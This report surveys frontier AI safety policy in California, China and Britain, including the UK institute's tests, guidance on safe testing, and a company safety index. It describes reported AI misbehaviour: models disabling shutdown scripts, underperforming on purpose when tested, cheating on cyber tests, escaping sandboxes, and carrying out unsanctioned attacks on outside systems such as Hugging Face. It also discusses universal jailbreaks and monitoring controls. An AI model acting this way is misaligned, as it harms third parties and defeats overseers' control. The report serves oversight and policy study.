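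**Incident reports.** The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The law currently defines an incident so narrowly that the office may receive too few reports from developers to learn much. If the Legislature widens the definition to include escapes from tests, OpenAI's 80 cases suggest that the office could receive hundreds of reports a year from the whole industry. Officials would then need to distinguish a model that briefly reached a forbidden website from one that hacked a hospital, and a four-item form might not provide enough detail.

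Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. The "verify" half of the approach depends on this capacity because the act gives no state body the right to routinely test models or inspect companies' records.

### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The biggest difference in Illinois's law is that it requires outside evaluation. New York's legislature defined incidents more broadly. Under the bill that awaited the governor's signature in autumn 2025, companies would have to report events that gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. The San Francisco Public Press reported that these included the theft or "escape" of a model and a model acting without a user's request. Under that definition, Alder would probably have had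 to report that a spy copied its weights.

Congress could override all three laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal ban on state AI rules that put nothing in their place would make Californian frameworks voluntary again and end the reporting duties. A federal law with equally strict incident reporting would change less, because SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead of its own. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a pre-emption proposal in a defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that similar laws in California and New York might better withstand such challenges.

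The courts could also weaken the law. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is arguing in court that a different California law, which requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, violates free speech. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that even if the company loses, an appeals court ruling could undermine other AI disclosure laws.

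## China's safety guidance and what its developers publish

California requires developers to publish their safety rules, while China's binding rules require them to give safety information mostly to officials. The Chinese rules focus on the content that AI products show the public. Weapons and loss of control are covered mainly in separate guidance, which companies can ignore without a direct penalty.

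Much of that guidance comes from TC260, a national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI.

| Text | Who is behind it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | The CAC and other ministries | Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public |
| Standard for labelling AI-generated content, 2025 | TC260 | Services that generate or spread such content |
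| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 | TC260, with companies and research institutes | Nobody |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | The AI Industry Alliance | Companies that sign, on their word alone |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the state backs, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing | Nobody |

### The national framework

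TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it each September since. Version 2.0 pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Alibaba, Huawei and several leading laboratories and universities contributed to that version.

Version 2.0 warns that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that look up documents while answering. It recommends keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. This is only a partial remedy, because a model may still find the excluded material online. To guard against loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

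Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 (official notice in 新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). It responds largely to AI agents and has a separate appendix on them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It attributes these cases to industry reports, so the committee, like California's experts, relied partly on what others had disclosed. It also warns that AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

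In a commentary published by the CAC and quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory had already called version 2.0 a "major leap" because its aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Sheehan and Singer are more cautious, noting that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They don't expect that to change.

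### How guidance can gain force

The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a television interview that the framework is not law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company (reprinted in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Judges deciding what a careful developer would have done might well consult it too, although they are not required to. Under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, and developers are expected to take more care with more autonomous systems (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

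The more common route is through technical standards. TC260 drafted a plan for these standards four months after version 1.0, and it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks ten days after version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

So far, China has moved quickly mainly on other subjects. Of four standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, only the one on labelling is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new duties for developers.

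China is drafting standards that come closer to addressing severe risks. A new TC260 working group on AI safety first met in March 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists agents, guardrails and risk grading among the committee's priorities for the year. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the group had 16 proposed national standards to discuss by May. A standard on agents may not address loss of control, since it could cover little more than data leaks and faulty tools.

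### What the regulator receives

A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public must register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and counts 302 systems registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

The company assesses its own product and submits the results. TC260's 2024 requirements for these assessments call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90% must be acceptable. The CAC publishes the names of the registered services but not the assessments.

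A Chinese developer can therefore be in the position of Birch, the hypothetical company that tested its model thoroughly and published nothing.

The hidden tests, however, barely cover severe risks. The 31 risks are mostly about political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and people's legal rights. A model that would give a novice useful help with a pathogen could still get 950 of 1,000 such questions right, because hardly anything in the assessment would reveal the problem. The registration duty also applies only to public services, so a company can use a powerful model internally without registering it.

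Officials acknowledge some of the gaps. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, another official expert quoted in the report, said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review and spot-check them. If regulators carry this out, they will have a better basis for trusting companies' claims than a Californian official who reads a published framework, but the public will still see little unless someone publishes the findings.

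### Seventeen companies' commitments

In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance announced safety commitments by 17 companies. The alliance belongs to CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry that also writes standards and tests models. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu, now called Z.ai (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories.

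The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about models' abilities and limits, and do research on frontier safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that these promises closely mirror the Seoul commitments.

The topics overlap, but the Chinese text omits the Seoul promise not to proceed with an intolerably risky model. The Chinese signatories agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but did not specify what happens when a model crosses one. They also set no deadline for publishing a framework. The text doesn't mention weapons, and its testing priorities for large models are general reasoning and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

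Seven months later, DeepSeek and other major signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. English-language research has hardly examined these self-reported accounts, and no English study appears to have scored them promise by promise, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House pledges.

### What developers publish on severe risks

None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in 2025 came from a Chinese company. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised one by signing the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself, and the other two joined days before the deadline. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never made that promise.

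The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which is a big commercial developer. If a model crosses a *yellow line*, which gives early warning, its developer should strengthen the safeguards before going further. If it crosses a *red line*, which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should stop development or deployment until the risk is under control. In the laboratory's first tests, which covered areas including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication, no model crossed a red line. A company could adopt the framework almost unchanged, but its publication doesn't commit any company to follow it.

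Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

DeepSeek has published more about safety than its reputation suggests. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o. It acknowledged that attackers could get dangerous instructions out of R1, and that anyone could weaken its protections by training the public version further. DeepSeek said the "risk control system" on its own service made the model considerably safer.

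Outside tests were less favourable. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, tested DeepSeek's website, where this system was presumably active, and got past the protections in about five minutes. Britain's AISI had needed up to seven hours for some of the models it tested, although the two groups may have attempted different things. CAISI, the American testing centre, reported in September 2025 that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it chose. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China on AI, but others can repeat the test because the weights are public.

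Information on the other developers is less complete. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models within weeks of a similarly capable competitor without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have judged the models safe, but readers could not check that judgement. By autumn 2026 there were signs of more activity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat to get a higher reward. These measures are relevant to severe risks, but little detail about them is available in English, and none amounts to a published threshold with a stated response.

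Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes from conversations in China that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority of their own. If that is right, the labs will put most of their safety effort into whatever the regulator tests, which so far is mainly content. Several of the people interviewed said that American limits on advanced chips can themselves undermine safety. A lab that is short of computing power has less to spare for tests, but it doesn't need more chips to write down a threshold or name a person who can stop a release.

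### What a developer can't do after releasing the weights

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, debuted at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Western guidance mostly assumes that developers still control their models after release. *Global AI Governance Overview* explains, for example, that under the EU code a company that finds a risk unacceptable may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies.

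| Practice | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Withdraw a dangerous model | The developer can close its own service, but copies remain |
| Repair a safeguard | It can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch |
| Monitor use and block abusers | Possible only on its own service |
| Give risky abilities only to vetted users | Impossible for anything the weights contain |
| Keep weapons material out of training | Still useful, though users can add such material later |
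| Test before release | Still possible, and more important |

Suppose a developer learns after releasing a model that a short prompt makes it explain how to attack a power grid. If the model is closed, the developer can block the prompt for everyone within hours. If it is open, the developer can warn people and release a corrected version, but an attacker will keep using the original. Tests before an open model's release therefore have to measure what the model could do after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards.

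In version 3.0, TC260 notes that users can remove or bypass an open model's protections and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because companies design their protections alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. The difficulty of auditing closed models is a real argument for openness. Britain's AISI temporarily lost access to new American models in September 2026, but nobody can cut off a tester who has already downloaded a model's weights. One outside evaluation of an open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, found that it was only months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

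Beijing has so far accepted the trade-off. The day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech that also warned of the technology's risks. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 that officials didn't consider open distribution of these models an unacceptable risk. The state's support has been substantial, but Meinhardt and Nong (2025) see no guarantee in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it will last. China introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

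A staged release lets a developer keep some control for longer. The developer can first offer the model only through its own service, watch how people misuse it, fix what it can, and publish the weights weeks or months later, much as the British list of 2023 suggested. This works only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release of the weights, which will be hard for a company that has already announced a date.

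## The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 work on technical best practice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its own findings, whereas Chinese regulators keep most of the test results they receive private. In autumn 2026, AISI began writing guidance for developers based on three years of testing.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the Prime Minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems, so that companies develop them securely and with appropriate transparency. Britain was ready to lead a global push on such standards, according to the Otago Daily Times (*UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*). On 12 October, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out what it sees as the main challenges and the practices developers most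 urgently need. Earlier that day, the AI minister had described it as an "initial view" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), so more detailed guidance may follow.

The institute argues that several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models have not kept pace with AI, especially now that risks emerge while a model is still in development. It wants to work out best practice with developers and others, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

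The route from a test to a standard would look like this:

1. A company gives AISI access to a model before release.
2. AISI tests the model's abilities and safeguards, and tells the company what it finds.
3. It compares results across models and years, and publishes the trends.
4. It judges which of the industry's practices no longer work well enough.
5. It asks developers to help create better ones.
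6. Standards bodies turn the practices that work into formal standards.

The October post makes the judgement and asks for help with better practices. Formal standards are still only a possibility.

### Testing models before release

AISI had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. In October 2024, it said it chooses models likely to match or surpass the best available. Late that year, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. According to a report of information given to Parliament, AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and its findings had led to changes before release.

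AISI's director said in March 2025 that companies take part because they want to know about any dangers in their software (Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). They get free tests from a team that now has more than 100 technical specialists. Government testers can also draw on national security expertise that a commercial tester may lack, such as knowledge of which step in making a weapon is hardest for a novice.

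Frontier companies sometimes cooperate with AISI on more than their models. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the companies' internal monitoring systems, which an outsider could hardly study without their help.

Companies see the results long before the public does. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how AISI uses them in its daily contact with developers, national security agencies and other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. That total is good evidence that the tests find real problems, but outsiders can't tell from it how serious the problems were or how many the companies fixed.

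### What the tests found

AISI brought its results together in the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems (AISI). 高 gives these figures from it:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% in 2023 | About 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person about an hour | Under 5% in 2023 | Over 40% |
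| Time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Hours |

In 2025, a model completed for the first time a cyber task that would normally require up to ten years of experience. On some cyber tasks, the length of work that models could do without human help doubled about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in two years, for example from one hour to eight hours. In spring 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

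A *universal jailbreak* is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. The time needed to find one rose about 40-fold, enough to turn ten minutes into almost seven hours. AISI still found one in every model it tested, and protection was weaker outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The safeguards had therefore become much better at stopping people who give up easily, but not determined experts. Two months after the report, AISI published an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so an attacker who can use it may need far less patience.

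The newest results come from *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which a model tries to carry out a complete attack. By early May 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attacks. On 1 December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

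These runs were easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the network was well secured, and the testers hadn't planted a weakness. AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is one of the few cases in which a government body has publicly checked a company's judgement about a capability threshold.

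### Why development itself has become risky

Since the British list of 2023, companies have begun to rely on unreleased models for their own work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

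Tests can be dangerous too. To find out how much damage a model could do, testers turn off its safeguards and give it the tools an attacker would have. If the model is very good at hacking, only the test environment is left to prevent harm.

AISI learned this from its own mistake in the 2026 cyber test. It had given AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access against real targets outside their task. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software or services that other people rely on.

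The institute had been studying how agents break out of test environments since at least March, when it published a benchmark on the subject. In the August incident, the testers had given the agents an outside connection, so they didn't need to break out. Even a perfect sandbox (an isolated computer environment) would not have helped if the test required that connection.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, helped with the repairs, and AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI described this as the first phase of the work.

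The problem appeared in more than one company's models. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model will respect a test's limits better than an older one.

### From findings to practices

Other results from 2026 also bear on how developers should work. The right-hand column of the table lists practical consequences inferred from the findings. These are not AISI's own recommendations.

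| Date in 2026 | What AISI found | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| February | An automated attack can find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems | Keep attacking its own safeguards after release |
| April | An agent in a sandbox worked out the institute's name and who was operating it | Check how much a test environment reveals |
| Early summer | Agents' measured ability changes when they may use more computing power | Test with as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford |
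| July | Cheating occurred in all of the institute's cyber capability tests | Read the logs before trusting a score |
| October | Filtering the training data of open biology models works, but later training may undo it | Combine filtering with other safeguards |

The finding about computing power affects more than cyber tests. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, stops each attempt at a task after $10 of computing and finds that its model succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker willing to spend $1,000 might succeed far more often. If Alder's framework requires stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, the company could stay below that threshold only because it ended its tests too early.

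AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways to monitor AI systems could become less effective as the technology develops.

### American and Australian guidance on safer testing

Other governments also issued advice in response to the year's incidents. In October, three American agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

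NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) arranges the practices in five stages. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Stage | Practices | What Alder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready | Name the people who may stop a test at night |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | Stage a harmless escape to see whether the alarm goes off |
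| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down the unwanted activity | Save the agent's logs before switching it off |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Repeat the staged escape on the repaired system |
| Report | Contact those affected; notify the government; inform the public | Call the owner of the computer that its agent entered |

The agencies also define a *control incident* as one or more agents taking significant actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, when neither the operator nor an attacker told them to. This is much wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody has to be hurt and the agent doesn't have to deceive anyone. It would probably cover AISI's own incident. But the practices are voluntary, so a company can follow the first nine practices and never inform the public.

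Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, appeared on 12 November. It covers tests of AI for hacking or cyber defence, particularly when an agent can run code, use passwords or reach a network, or when the testers have weakened the model's safeguards. Its intended readers include security chiefs at any organisation that runs such tests.

Its four main actions are practical:

- Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
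- Give it as few permissions as possible, and passwords that soon expire and that staff can quickly cancel.
- Rehearse the emergency shutdown.
- Fix weaknesses, and use what each incident reveals to improve the next test.

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. For example, Alder could instruct its agent to stay inside the test network, but the agent might ignore this if the answer it needs is outside. A network with no outside connection keeps the agent inside whether or not it follows instructions. If the test requires a connection, a password that expires after an hour limits how long the agent can misuse that password.

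Both documents cover agents, which the International Network's best practice of July 2026 leaves out. The documents help an organisation run a test without hurting anyone, but they don't explain how to interpret the result.

### What developers now publish

Secure test environments, written safety arguments before training continues, and incident disclosure all matter during development. OpenAI has addressed all three in public documents, in varying detail, since its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

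**Secure test environments.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a separate layer of protection for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, and tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour during internal use. After release, it adds larger-scale protections against misuse and misalignment.

This order fits the institute's view that risk begins before release. But readers can't judge how strong sandboxes are from a description. OpenAI already had controls meant to isolate its models in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Outsiders could judge the new arrangements better if OpenAI published how often its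 staff tried to break out of them and how often they succeeded.

As signatories of the EU code, Anthropic and Google give their detailed evidence mainly to the AI Office, so the public can't easily compare their sandboxes with OpenAI's.

**Safety arguments during training.** In August 2024, AISI announced a research programme on *safety cases*, which it defined as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, such as a training run. That November, it published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

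For a training run, Alder's main claim might be that its model can't affect any computer outside the company. It would need to support this with smaller claims: the network has no outside connection, the monitors detect attempts to create one, and staff can stop the run within a minute. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of a drill. If staff took ten minutes to stop the run in a drill, the argument would fail on the third claim, and reviewers would know what Alder had to fix.

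In September 2026, OpenAI proposed initial guidelines for safety arguments, covering technical safeguards, operating procedures and how to investigate misbehaviour by a model. The company wants such documentation to be compulsory, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

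OpenAI's proposal is close to the safety cases AISI had been researching for two years. The similarity doesn't prove that AISI persuaded OpenAI, since safety cases are common in other dangerous industries and OpenAI had recently had a serious accident. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar purpose, but the company doesn't have to write one before each stage of training.

OpenAI's November document has a section on responding to and disclosing incidents. The next test of this policy will be whether OpenAI discloses incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. California's lawsuit alleges that the company has kept most of its losses of control during testing from the public.

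AISI's handling of its own incident is a better model. It published an incident report, followed on 1 October by an account of its security changes and on 23 October by an investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Outsiders can follow the case from the accident to the repairs. Companies may find such openness harder because they could lose customers and investors, but the same sequence of documents would suit them equally well.

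### How companies have responded

Developers were working with AISI before it asked for help with best practice. The institute announced a broader research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous abilities, safeguards and society's resilience. It has also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.

OpenAI's general policy proposal goes further than AISI's request. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, and the firms that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. It also wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI didn't write the proposal in response to AISI, and it has an interest in the harmonised rules it requests, which would spare it from following a different set in every state or country.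 Still, it is unusual for a large developer to call for legal duties on a subject where the government's own testers ask only for cooperation.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a parallel, non-governmental pledge.

### Seventeen days without new models

All of AISI's work with unreleased models depends on developers submitting them. In September 2026, three days after the Prime Minister's speech at the UN, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

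The immediate cause was the White House's request that American agencies review the models first. British ministers and officials then spent several weeks negotiating with the companies and the US government, including at the UN meeting in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that these talks had aimed "to retain access" and that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Access had lapsed for 17 days, which is easy to miss from that wording. The gap may have been longer for Anthropic's models, because the company's first refusal came earlier.

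A delay that long matters a great deal when companies release models quickly. If Alder gave AISI a model four weeks before launch, in line with the EU code's guidance on testing time, and then withdrew it for 17 days, the testers would have only 11 days left. They might measure the model's abilities in that time, but Alder would have hardly any time to fix a serious weakness and let them check the fix.

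The institute still published its results on GPT-6 Astra during the interruption. It had also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests until about the start of October, so it probably couldn't have run those on a new model for part of the 17 days anyway. The damage may have been modest this time, but a request from Washington was enough to cut off Britain's main source of early evidence, and nothing in British law would have prevented a longer interruption.

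### Ten gaps in the British system

On 18 November, five weeks after access returned, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report calls AISI's work invaluable but lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements around it. Voluntary best practice could narrow some of them. The assessments in the right-hand column are not the committee's.

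| Gap | Could voluntary best practice help? |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly: testers can show what a threshold means, but not decide how much risk society should accept |
| 2. No legal power to get access to models | No |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Partly: AISI can check claims when a company agrees |
| 4. Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Yes, if companies follow it |
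| 5. No proof of safety before release | Partly: it could set a common format for safety cases |
| 6. No compulsory incident reporting | Partly: it could define an incident, but companies could still keep quiet |
| 7. No power to restrict or stop a release | No |
| 8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly: better tests before a developer publishes a model's weights |
| 9. Inadequate liability and compensation | Indirectly: a court could use it to judge whether a developer was careful |
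| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | No |

The committee objects to relying on cooperation mainly because it doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". For example, AISI might test Alder's model and conclude that it could help a novice build a weapon, while Alder thinks the risk is acceptable. AISI could explain its evidence and try to persuade Alder not to launch the model, but it has no power to stop the launch.

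In October, the minister, Narayan, appealed to developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Each company decides for itself whether its control of the risks is adequate.

The government has started work on some of the other gaps. It is considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, could help it learn about AI incidents and near misses. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, so it might lead a hospital to report that its AI system failed, but not a developer to report that an agent escaped during a private test. The government also wants to use British expertise in computer hardware to help verify claims about how companies develop and run their models.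 It is also planning how to respond if AI agents cause serious harm.

The committee wants a broader strategy. It suggests Britain may need five approaches at once: laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for violations, criminal penalties for using models to cause harm, and an international convention. It is collecting evidence on the convention for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

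### Should the institute stay a non-regulator?

A tester without legal powers has some advantages. AISI can't fine a company that shows it a serious flaw, so the company's engineers can speak more freely. AISI has studied companies' internal monitors and received at least one unreleased version of a model, a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A regulator might get little more than the documents the law requires, after the company's lawyers had read them.

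The practices are also immature. AISI's director warned in 2025 against expecting mature standards for today's AI while developers are already looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. Voluntary guidance is easier to correct than compulsory rules. If AISI had made its own test procedures compulsory in July 2026, companies would have had to copy an arrangement that failed a few weeks later.

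A third argument is that legal powers might achieve little on their own. The committee acknowledges that most of the companies with the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. If British law required a company to provide a model that the White House wanted withheld, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments. It might launch later in Britain, or not at all.

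But goodwill is least reliable for the most important tests. A company has little reason to refuse a routine evaluation, and much more reason if it expects a bad result just before an expensive launch or if a more powerful government asks it to refuse. Legal powers would at least give Britain something to negotiate with, such as access to its market.

Narayan's own historical comparison supports stronger powers for AISI. In the October speech, the minister recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate of four. Narayan used the example to argue that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI has far more experts than that inspectorate had, but it has no law to enforce.

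Britain could keep most of the advantages of both approaches by separating the roles. A regulator would have the power to demand access, require incident reports and stop a release, while AISI would continue to test models and develop best practice. It would be difficult to decide what AISI must tell the regulator. Companies would treat AISI as a regulator if it reported every flaw, but if it reported nothing, the regulator would have to make its most important decisions without the government's best evidence. Requiring AISI to report only the dangers a company refuses to fix would protect most of companies' trust in it and give them a reason to fix those dangers.

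## How outsiders check what developers publish

Britain's AI Security Institute sees an unreleased model only if the developer submits it, and most other outsiders never see one. Outsiders can read what companies publish, which takes few resources and lets them compare many companies, or they can ask to work inside a company. Working inside produces much better evidence, but few organisations have done it, and the companies have largely set the terms.

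### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. The institute graded six companies in November 2024 and nine in the latest edition, published in July 2026.

The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It used company documents, research papers and benchmark results, and sent the companies a survey about matters that are rarely public, such as protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and the results for three of the six areas.

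| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
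| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Four of the eight companies graded in both editions did worse in the later one, and only Meta did better. The top rankings have changed little since July 2025, when OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*).

Companies do worst on existential safety, which covers their plans to keep control of highly advanced AI. Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had already received some of the lowest possible grades in this area in December 2025, as Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. In 2026, the reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They doubted that methods for reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

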